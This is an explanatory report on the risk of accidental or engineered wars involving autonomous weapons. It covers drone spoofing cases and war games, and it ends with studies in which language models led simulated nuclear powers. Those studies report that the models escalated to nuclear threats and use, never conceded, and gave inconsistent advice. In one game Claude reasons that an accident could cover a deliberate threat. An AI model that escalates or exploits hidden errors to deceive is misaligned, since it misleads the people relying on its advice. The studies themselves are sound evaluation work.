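In other respects, a battle is harder to repair than a market. Low prices attracted buyers, which helped the market recover within the hour, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. In a war, no authority can undo an air strike, and destroyed bases and dead soldiers give governments reasons to keep fighting.

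National leaders also still decide on major moves such as invasions and nuclear attacks. Defenders of the view that wars are not accidents can point out that somebody would have to decide beforehand to authorise automated retaliation. But leaders who approved each rule separately might not foresee how the rules would interact with an enemy's.

### Horowitz on speed and deterrence

The speed of automated weapons could make war more likely before any have been fired. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by planning to launch on warning, or by authorising local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The fear could have this effect even if the weapons turned out to be slower than expected. An earlier Horowitz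 seminar, summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, made the related point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

In the earlier example of crisis stability, a government would strike first if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 50 per cent. If fast weapons made being struck first twice as bad, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

Horowitz also gives good reasons to doubt that states would act this way. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want reliable control over their most destructive weapons. Nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeats. Software that detected a launch sooner could give leaders more time to decide. Conventional and nuclear forces that share a command network are a harder case, because an attack on one may disable the other.

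Horowitz expects AI's effect on nuclear stability to depend mainly on a state's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government has little reason to automate dangerously if it is confident its weapons would survive, and much more if it fears losing them. The risk may therefore be greater in a weaker nuclear state than in the country with the most advanced AI. This is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about the effect.

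GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk that treated speed and reduced human control as separate features of autonomous weapons. The distinction helps explain why so few existing weapons could take part in a flash war, since both sides would need weapons that act fast and can retaliate on their own. The Phalanx is fast, but humans supervise it, while the Harpy operates without supervision but may take hours to attack.

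### Whether a flash war has happened

No flash war is publicly known to have happened. In Ukraine, the autonomous drones described so far attack people, vehicles and buildings, but they do not set off automatic counterattacks. In the 2026 war with Iran, software sped up American targeting, but officers approved the strikes and the fighting lasted for months.

When an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar in 2003, no system on the Patriot side was set to retaliate, and both crews belonged to the same armed forces. The closest thing to a test between rivals is a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems contributed to escalation.

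The lack of real flash wars is only mildly reassuring, because no two opponents are known to have faced each other with large numbers of weapons set to retaliate automatically. A few months of patrols without incident would not show how those weapons would react to the first mistaken shot. Financial regulators, by contrast, know roughly how often prices run out of control, because fast trading programs have competed every day for years.

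## Drones deceived or diverted by an enemy

Someone could deliberately cause the first shot of a flash war by deceiving another country's weapons. Interference with navigation has already sent armed drones from the war in Ukraine into countries that are not fighting. Between September 2025 and November 2026, stray drones entered at least six NATO members. None of these incidents led to fighting between NATO and Russia, though one helped bring down Latvia's government.

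### Four kinds of interference

An enemy can attack a drone's radio signals, its software or the pictures its software relies on.

| Interference | How it works | What the weapon might do | How hard it is to find who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns out the control link or the satellite signals | Crash, drift, or switch to an autonomous mode | Receivers can locate the jammer, but its owner may only have been protecting a target |
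| False navigation signals | A transmitter imitates the satellites, so the drone miscalculates its position | Fly to the wrong place with no sign of a fault | Receivers can locate the transmitter while it is on. Afterwards, investigators need the drone's records |
| Intrusion into software or supply chains | Someone alters the code or a component, perhaps years before the weapon enters service | Anything the software controls, including a change of target | Very hard, and the analysis can take months |
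| Misleading images and decoys | Dummies or markings fool the software that recognises targets, or tampered training pictures teach it errors | Attack a dummy, ignore a real target, or attack something civilian | Easy for a dummy on its owner's land, hard for tampered pictures |

False navigation signals send a drone off course in the opposite direction to the position error they create. If they make the drone appear 10 kilometres too far west, the autopilot compensates and the drone ends up 10 kilometres east of its target. Someone can therefore divert a drone while knowing almost nothing about it, but to make it hit a particular building, they would also have to know where it was going.

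Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, cites an estimate that software flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average. A weapon that patrols for a long time out of contact gives an enemy more time to find a flaw, and its owners may be unable to repair the software or recall the weapon. Vignard adds that operators who are used to surprising moves from an AI system may not recognise one as a sign of sabotage.

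### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

On 4 December 2011 an RQ-170, an American stealth drone on a CIA spying mission, came down in north-eastern Iran. Four days later Iranian television showed it apparently almost intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

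The drone's good condition fits the engineer's account. In 2012 Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the University of Texas, led a demonstration in which false GPS signals took a small civilian drone off course. But civilian receivers are much easier to deceive. The US military encrypts its GPS signal, and an aircraft like the RQ-170 would normally also carry inertial sensors, which track its movements without any outside signal. Iran hid the drone's underside when it displayed the aircraft, which suggests a rough landing. The engineer said the landing was rough because the site was a few metres higher or lower than the drone's base.

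A fault, or jamming followed by a crash-landing, would also explain the evidence, and neither would have required Iran to get around the encryption. The full claim is therefore probably exaggerated, although the public evidence cannot rule it out.

The loss did not lead to escalation. American officials reportedly considered a secret mission to recover or destroy the drone but rejected it because Iran might have treated it as an act of war. President Barack Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused. In 1960, by contrast, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The Soviet leader walked out because President Eisenhower would not apologise, so a drone might have caused the same quarrel, but the matter would have been easier to drop without a prisoner to put on trial.

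### False warships off Crimea

Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other ships can avoid them, but the system does not check that the messages are true. On the night of 18 June 2021, webcams showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen moored in Odesa, while public tracking websites showed them leaving the port and approaching to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

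Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studies ship-tracking data, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from Europe, Russia and the United States, going back to 2020. He could not determine who made them. The culprit may not have needed a radio, because ship-tracking websites collect reports from volunteers' receivers and someone could have sent the false data directly to the websites.

Five days after the false voyage, HMS Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said that it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, but Britain denied this and said the Russians had been holding a gunnery exercise. Nobody has shown that the false track influenced what Russia did, and the Russian fleet had radar and could observe the destroyer's position directly.

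The same data could do more harm in software that combines many sources on one screen, as Maven does, if nobody had configured it to treat AIS as unreliable. A government could also later cite a false track as evidence that a rival's ship had been somewhere it had not.

### Whether Russia meant to send drones into Poland

During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, about two dozen Russian drones crossed into Poland. Most were Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys. Russia denied that it had targeted Poland, and the head of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming by both sides, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

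Soon after Russian drones flew into Poland, Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* offered some support for the view that they had done so by accident, because the Gerbera drones probably had basic antennas that an enemy could easily jam or deceive. The wreckage weakened that argument, as Militarnyi's *Iranian Jamming-Resistant GNSS Antennas Found on Russian Drones that Flew into Poland* reports that the drones had jamming-resistant antennas and extra fuel tanks that extended their normal range of 700 kilometres. Experts quoted by Polskie Radio also rejected the claim that Ukrainian jamming had pushed the drones over the border.

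Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, said in a report carried by Newsday that one or two drones might have malfunctioned, but that it "defies imagination" that 19 had done so. This would be a very strong argument if each drone went astray independently. If, for example, 400 drones flew that night and each had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland, four would do so on average, and the chance of 19 or more would be below one in ten million. But drones that fly together pass the same jammers, so a single cause could divert all 19.

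The extra fuel is better evidence of intent, though a decoy circling over western Ukraine to distract air defences would also need it. Overall, the evidence makes a deliberate incursion more likely than an accident. If it was deliberate, nobody deceived the drones, and Russia may have wanted to see how NATO would react.

Poland took two months to establish some basic facts about the drones. The first photographs and statements from prosecutors indicated that they carried no explosives. In November, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz disclosed that some of the drones, including some decoys, had carried explosives (Krychkovska, 2025, *Threat from Russian drones in September was more serious than previously thought*). His revised count was 23 drones, some of which flew 300 kilometres into the country (Euromaidan Press, 2025, *Poland revises drone threat assessment*).

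### Who diverted the Ukrainian drones

In 2026 many of the drones that strayed into the Baltic states and Finland were Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking oil ports in north-western Russia, and in late March its drones crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, concludes that Russian electronic warfare probably knocked them off course. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts 24 incidents from the start of 2025 to 21 May 2026, some with Russian drones and some with Ukrainian ones, and suggests the true number is higher.

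Ukraine says Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO countries. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in March that Ukraine had intelligence to this effect, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). He repeated the charge after two drones hit an oil depot at Rēzekne in Latvia on 7 May. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called this the strongest public confirmation so far. But the claim comes from Ukraine, which launched the drones and has an obvious reason to blame someone else.

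Finland's investigation is more independent. Police and border guards examined four drones that came down in March and April and concluded that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that strong satellite-navigation interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather both contributed. This makes interference the likely cause, but it does not establish that Russia wanted the drones to go to Finland, because jamming meant only to protect the ports could have had the same effect.

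It would be surprising for drones to hit an oil depot 40 kilometres inside Latvia by accident. Russia may have chosen it, or two of the many stray drones may have come down there by chance. The drones may also have carried software for recognising fuel tanks and found some in the wrong country. The last possibility is speculation, but it illustrates how interference could do more harm when a weapon is autonomous. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates will usually hit a field or a forest if its position reading is wrong, whereas one that searches for a type of target will look for the nearest match.

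The worst case in Romania had a different cause. On 29 May a Russian drone hit a block of flats in Galați after Ukrainian air defences reportedly struck it over the Danube and knocked it off course (Aris, 2026, *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block*). Air defences can therefore send a weapon across a border even when they hit it.

### Why the incidents stayed contained

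In the most recent large incident, on 11 November 2026, at least four drones strayed over the Baltic states during Ukrainian attacks on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

| Incident | Harm | Response | What helped to contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, September 2025 | A damaged house, probably from a NATO missile | Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones, and Poland called for NATO consultations | No deaths, and doubt about Russia's intent |
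| Baltic states, March 2026 | A drone hit a power station's chimney without interrupting supply | NATO jets took off in Estonia | All three governments blamed Russia's war and not Ukraine |
| Finland, March and April 2026 | Four crashes and one explosion | A criminal investigation | Ukraine apologised |
| Rēzekne, May 2026 | Four damaged oil tanks, all empty | French jets took off but nobody shot the drones down | Ukraine admitted that the drones were its own |
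| Galați, May 2026 | Minor injuries to a mother and her child | Romania closed a Russian consulate and asked NATO for anti-drone equipment | No deaths, and signs of an accident |
| Baltic states, November 2026 | No reported injuries | NATO jets took off, and residents received warnings to take shelter | No deaths, and months of similar incidents |

Poland requested talks under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which lets a member that feels threatened consult the others. Within days NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?* reports that none of the Baltic governments signalled in March that it would invoke Article 4 or the collective defence promise in Article 5. After Galați, Romania's foreign minister said Article 4 talks could be justified, according to European Pravda's *Romanian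 foreign minister* (2026).

Ukraine's stray drones were much easier to handle because Ukraine and the Baltic states are friends. Two rivals would have had fewer ways to reassure each other. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who described "daily contact" between Ukraine and the Baltic states. In June, Ukraine also promised to send counter-drone specialists to the Baltic states and Romania (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine to send counter-drone experts to Romania and Baltic states, Zelensky says*).

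The outcome was very different in 2018, when an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel and an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Israel then bombed the base that had controlled the drone, Syrian air defences brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked a dozen more targets, all within a day. Israel saw the flight as a deliberate act by an enemy and had no reason to wait for an investigation. Israel said Iran had copied the drone from the captured RQ-170.

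Höller attributes the lack of deaths from stray Ukrainian drones largely to luck. The Russian drone that crashed in Galați hit a building where people were living. If it had killed thirty of them, the "proportional measures" promised by the Romanian president, quoted in WNYC's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2*, might have gone beyond closing a consulate.

The incidents nevertheless did political damage. Latvia's defence minister resigned after the Rēzekne incident, and a quarrel in the governing coalition led the prime minister to announce her resignation on 14 May. Meduza's *Last week Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* (2026) describes how Russian outlets spread the false claim that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. A commentator quoted in EDMO's *How Russian propaganda created the tale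 of Baltics opening the skies* called the alleged opening "a direct casus belli", a reason to go to war. On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service warned that it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were, but Russia did not act on the threat.

Governments have also become more willing to shoot down drones. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia for the first time, and in June another drone was shot down over Latvia, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026). Romania had shot down four by mid-August, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026). In October it destroyed two jet-powered drones near the Black Sea port of Sulina, days before a NATO meeting it had requested, according to Zoria's *Romania downs two Russian jet drones near Sulina*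 (2026).

These shootdowns are good evidence that uncrewed aircraft can make a crisis safer. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that it said had crossed its border. One of the two airmen died, and Russia imposed sanctions. NATO has since destroyed Russian drones repeatedly without a comparable reaction. But Russia would be very unlikely to send crewed aircraft towards the border in such numbers, so drones also create many more chances for something to go wrong. They also leave little time to decide. Romanian forces had four minutes between detecting the Galați drone and the impact, Small Wars Journal reports, and could not fire while it was still over Ukraine.

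### Weak security inside the weapons

None of the border incidents is known to have involved an intrusion into a drone's software, but testers have found such intrusions easy. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed Pentagon tests of weapons under development from 2012 to 2017 and reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them.

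A two-person test team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on the operators' screens with instructions to insert two quarters to continue. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Officials still believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. Vignard cites a similar earlier warning from the Pentagon's head of testing about the weapons his office examined in 2014.

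GAO's later reviews found slow progress. In 2020 it found that many programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments late. In 2021 it reported that programmes had better access to experts and were doing more testing, but three of the five it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. GAO did not name the weapons in its examples, and it reviewed all kinds of weapon, so its findings do not show how secure autonomous weapons are. Intruders may need less skill than they did in 2018, given that AI models broke into several companies by mistake in 2026.

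### Decoys and software that recognises targets

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how eight US Marines tested a robot that engineers had spent six days training to detect people. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a small fir tree. The software had learned to recognise walking Marines, so it missed people who moved or looked different.

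Russia has tried something similar with its bombers by laying car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, the US Central Command official who described Maven's use in air strikes, said in 2024 that tyres could stop image-recognition software from identifying an aircraft. Ukraine's drones hit some of these bombers in June 2025, but the attack did little to test whether tyres work against software, because pilots guided many of the drones by video and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

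There is more public evidence from 2026 about jamming than about decoys. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that AI on their Bumblebee drones could pick out a target and follow it despite jamming, with or without a pilot. Their account appears in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an October interview with a spokesman for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone-guidance company. The interview also discusses whether dummy targets can deceive such software. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army has published figures on how often decoys work, and both have good reason to keep them secret.

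A decoy usually makes a conflict less dangerous because the weapon destroys a dummy target and kills nobody. But deception could widen a war if it caused software to identify a hospital or a neutral ship as a military target. Vignard gives the civilian example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it as a speed limit sign. To do this to a weapon, an enemy would need knowledge of its software or access to the images used to train it.

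### Johnson's account of catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party deceives or provokes two states into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, and Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that AI and cyber weapons have made it more plausible. His shorter account, Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, includes a scenario with these steps:

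1. A third party, which need not be a state, picks two nuclear-armed rivals.
2. It deceives them with manipulated data, false signals or a flood of social media posts.
3. Each rival believes that the other is responsible.
4. In a crisis, leaders expect the worst and do not check the evidence thoroughly.
5. One of them attacks first, because it thinks the other is about to.
6. The other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

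Johnson also imagines someone slipping faked satellite images of moving missile launchers and a faked video of generals plotting an attack into a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. He thinks too much information, and too much trust in the software that sorts it, would make the fourth step more likely.

His real examples stop well short of war. In 2016 a false news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the exchange went no further. The case suggests that it is easy to provoke an angry statement, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could provoke an attack.

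An autonomous weapon could make the deception more convincing. Instead of faking evidence of an attack, the third party could divert someone else's weapon and use it to carry out an attack, leaving wreckage that implicated the weapon's owner. Automated retaliation would remove the fourth step. Vignard recalls an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, that an American programme called MonsterMind might one day strike back automatically at the source of a cyberattack. Anyone able to fake the source of an attack could then choose the target of the retaliation.

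### How likely a catalytic war is

The plotter needs four things to go right: it must plant the deception, the deception must point to the intended culprit, nobody must expose it in time, and the victim must respond with force. If each had a 50 per cent chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis, the chances of the last two might rise to 90 per cent each, which would bring the total to about 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a plotter would do best to wait for a crisis that somebody else had started. Even then, a third country would risk retaliation from both sides if they discovered what it had done, and the war itself might harm it.

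If Ukraine is right about the Baltic drones, Russia has already tried a mild version of this tactic by diverting Ukrainian drones into friendly countries. The incidents strained Ukraine's relations with those countries and contributed to the fall of a government, but did not make them enemies. Latvia's officials took several days to confirm publicly where the drones had come from, and Finland's investigators took about five months to report, but neither country lost anything militarily by waiting.

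Johnson writes that a plot could fail if someone exposes the deception or if the two rivals reassure each other through private channels. Both take time, and a government that fears losing its weapons within minutes may not have enough. After two dozen stray drones, a government will probably assume that the next one is an accident too. That assumption protects against a false accusation, but it would also let an enemy pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

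Autonomy makes some deceptions harder. If a drone has no radio link, nobody can jam or take over that link, and Vignard notes that some people see this as an argument for autonomous weapons. A drone that navigates by terrain matching can also ignore false satellite signals. These advantages might have kept some of the Ukrainian drones out of Latvia. But an enemy can still tamper with the software before launch or mislead the camera during flight, and without a radio link, nobody can call the drone back if they discover the deception.

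A drone with both satellite and camera navigation could compare the two positions and abandon its attack if they differed by more than a few kilometres. This would help little over the Gulf of Finland, where the interference was strong and open water has no landmarks for the camera.

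## War games with people, drones and language models

The stray drones that NATO members shot down in 2025 and 2026 suggest that uncrewed aircraft can make a crisis safer, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, argued in a 2024 position paper that uncrewed weapons make escalation more likely. They reasoned that a government risks less political backlash for using force when none of its own soldiers can die, so it will start more small conflicts, some of which will grow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the group wanted a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans and more openness about the weapons that armies plan and deploy.

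The first part of this argument has fairly good evidence. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies which found that American presidents, officials and voters were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. It is much less clear that the resulting small conflicts grow. That depends largely on how a government responds when it loses a drone, and real cases seldom allow a fair comparison with the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber, and Russia then attacked Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the bomber was also more valuable than the drone, and it was Russia's second loss in two months.

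### Officers who lost a drone

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, removed such differences by running war games, exercises in which players decide how to respond to an invented crisis. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, randomly assigned each team one of two versions of the crisis, and gave them 30 minutes to recommend a response. In both versions, a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

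None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all the teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They also joked about the loss, and one officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the fighting, for example by attacking a single missile site or hangars where few people were likely to be.

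Only seven teams played, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes and the other four did not. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

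The players were Americans advising a military commander, and politicians who have to face voters might respond differently. They also lost only one drone, of an old and fairly cheap type. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, so a country might stop showing restraint after a series of losses, especially if it had few drones to spare.

### The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019

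On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, and that this would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

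The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, but he also gave the expected Iranian deaths as a reason not to attack, so he might have gone ahead with a plan that endangered fewer people. The case also shows that losing a drone can bring a government very close to an attack, although none of the drone teams in the war games recommended one.

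Iran may have fired on the drone partly because nobody was on board. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby. Lin-Greenberg found in a separate war game that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone.

### When extra incidents outweigh restraint

Lin-Greenberg agrees with part of the lower-cost argument. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones encourage leaders to start confrontations, making conflict more frequent but generally less intense. He had made the same prediction earlier in *Game of Drones*. His disagreement with Simmons-Edler and colleagues is therefore about whether the extra incidents outweigh the milder responses.

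Suppose that crewed patrols lead to 10 shootdowns over some period, each with a 4 per cent chance of starting a war, and that each drone shootdown has a 1 per cent chance. The crewed patrols would cause 0.4 wars on average, and drones would cause fewer only if they led to fewer than 40 shootdowns. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The war games could not do so because every game began with an aircraft already lost.

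The restraint Lin-Greenberg found is also restraint by the side that lost the drone. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill people on the other side, and their government may retaliate even though the weapon had nobody on board. His games are good evidence about uncrewed patrols and surveillance flights, but they offer little reassurance about a drone that fires by mistake.

### RAND's game with automated forces

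RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game about a conventional conflict in which both people and machines make decisions. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. Some changed the level of autonomy to show the other side that they were determined to fight. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

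This makes the flash war idea somewhat more believable, because it suggests why a government might choose dangerous settings. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more convincing, since the government can no longer easily back down. But an opponent cannot see a software setting the way it can see a warship move, so it may miss the signal or learn of it only when the weapons start firing.

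RAND also found that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, because if a country is unlikely to go to war over a lost drone, its rival has less to fear from shooting one down. A government may therefore have to choose between patrols whose loss is less likely to lead to war and patrols that an enemy is more reluctant to attack.

The institute called its study exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios. A single game also can't show whether slower weapons would have prevented the escalation.

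### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers have since run war games in which large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replace the human players. In the best-known early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

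They scored each action by its severity. A peaceful step scored −2, posturing scored 4, non-violent escalation 12, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Average scores rose at the start for every model, and no model reduced its score significantly over the two weeks. These are the results from the calm world:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
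| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Companies do not sell such models as advisers, but Rivera and colleagues point out that users can undo much of the safety training in other models.

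The table also shows how much the conclusions depend on the scoring. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although GPT-4 attacked nobody and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. The score adds up everything a country does, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. A reader concerned mainly with nuclear war would rank the two models in the opposite order.

### Payne's nuclear crises

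In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a defence scholar at King's College London, had three newer models play a longer game against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

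The next table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of the games it played. Tactical weapons are nuclear weapons meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Made nuclear threats or displays | Used tactical weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
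| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same share. News reports therefore used the figure in two ways, both correct. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to threats, while in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne describes nuclear use itself as "near-universal".

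None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. A developer who tested it only without a deadline might have thought it was cautious enough to be safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

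### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne's game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and telling only that model. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. A 6 per cent chance of an accident per move would produce about that rate in a game of average length, so even infrequent errors can affect most crises if they last long enough.

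When a model had information that its own move was an accident, it sometimes tried to exploit its opponent's ignorance of this. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a nuclear threat it was about to make on purpose. Ukraine, by contrast, apologised when its drones crashed in Finland. Governments that let software manage a crisis could stop admitting such mistakes unless they instruct the software to disclose them.

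Accidents also caused two of the three strategic wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose strategic war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, takes its title from this ratio and questions how Payne designed the rule. His accidents could only make a move more aggressive, but real malfunctions can also stop a weapon from firing, so the rule exaggerates how much accidents escalate a crisis.

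### The same question asked five times

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a long game. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises that might escalate. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

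In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 had very different results in this test and Payne's. Some of the gap arises because Payne's games were longer, which gave the model more chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. But GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of Payne's games, so the longer contest must also have affected its choices.

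The answers were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily safe.

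The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. The average share of nuclear options was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries plan to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. Some answers about China, for instance, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

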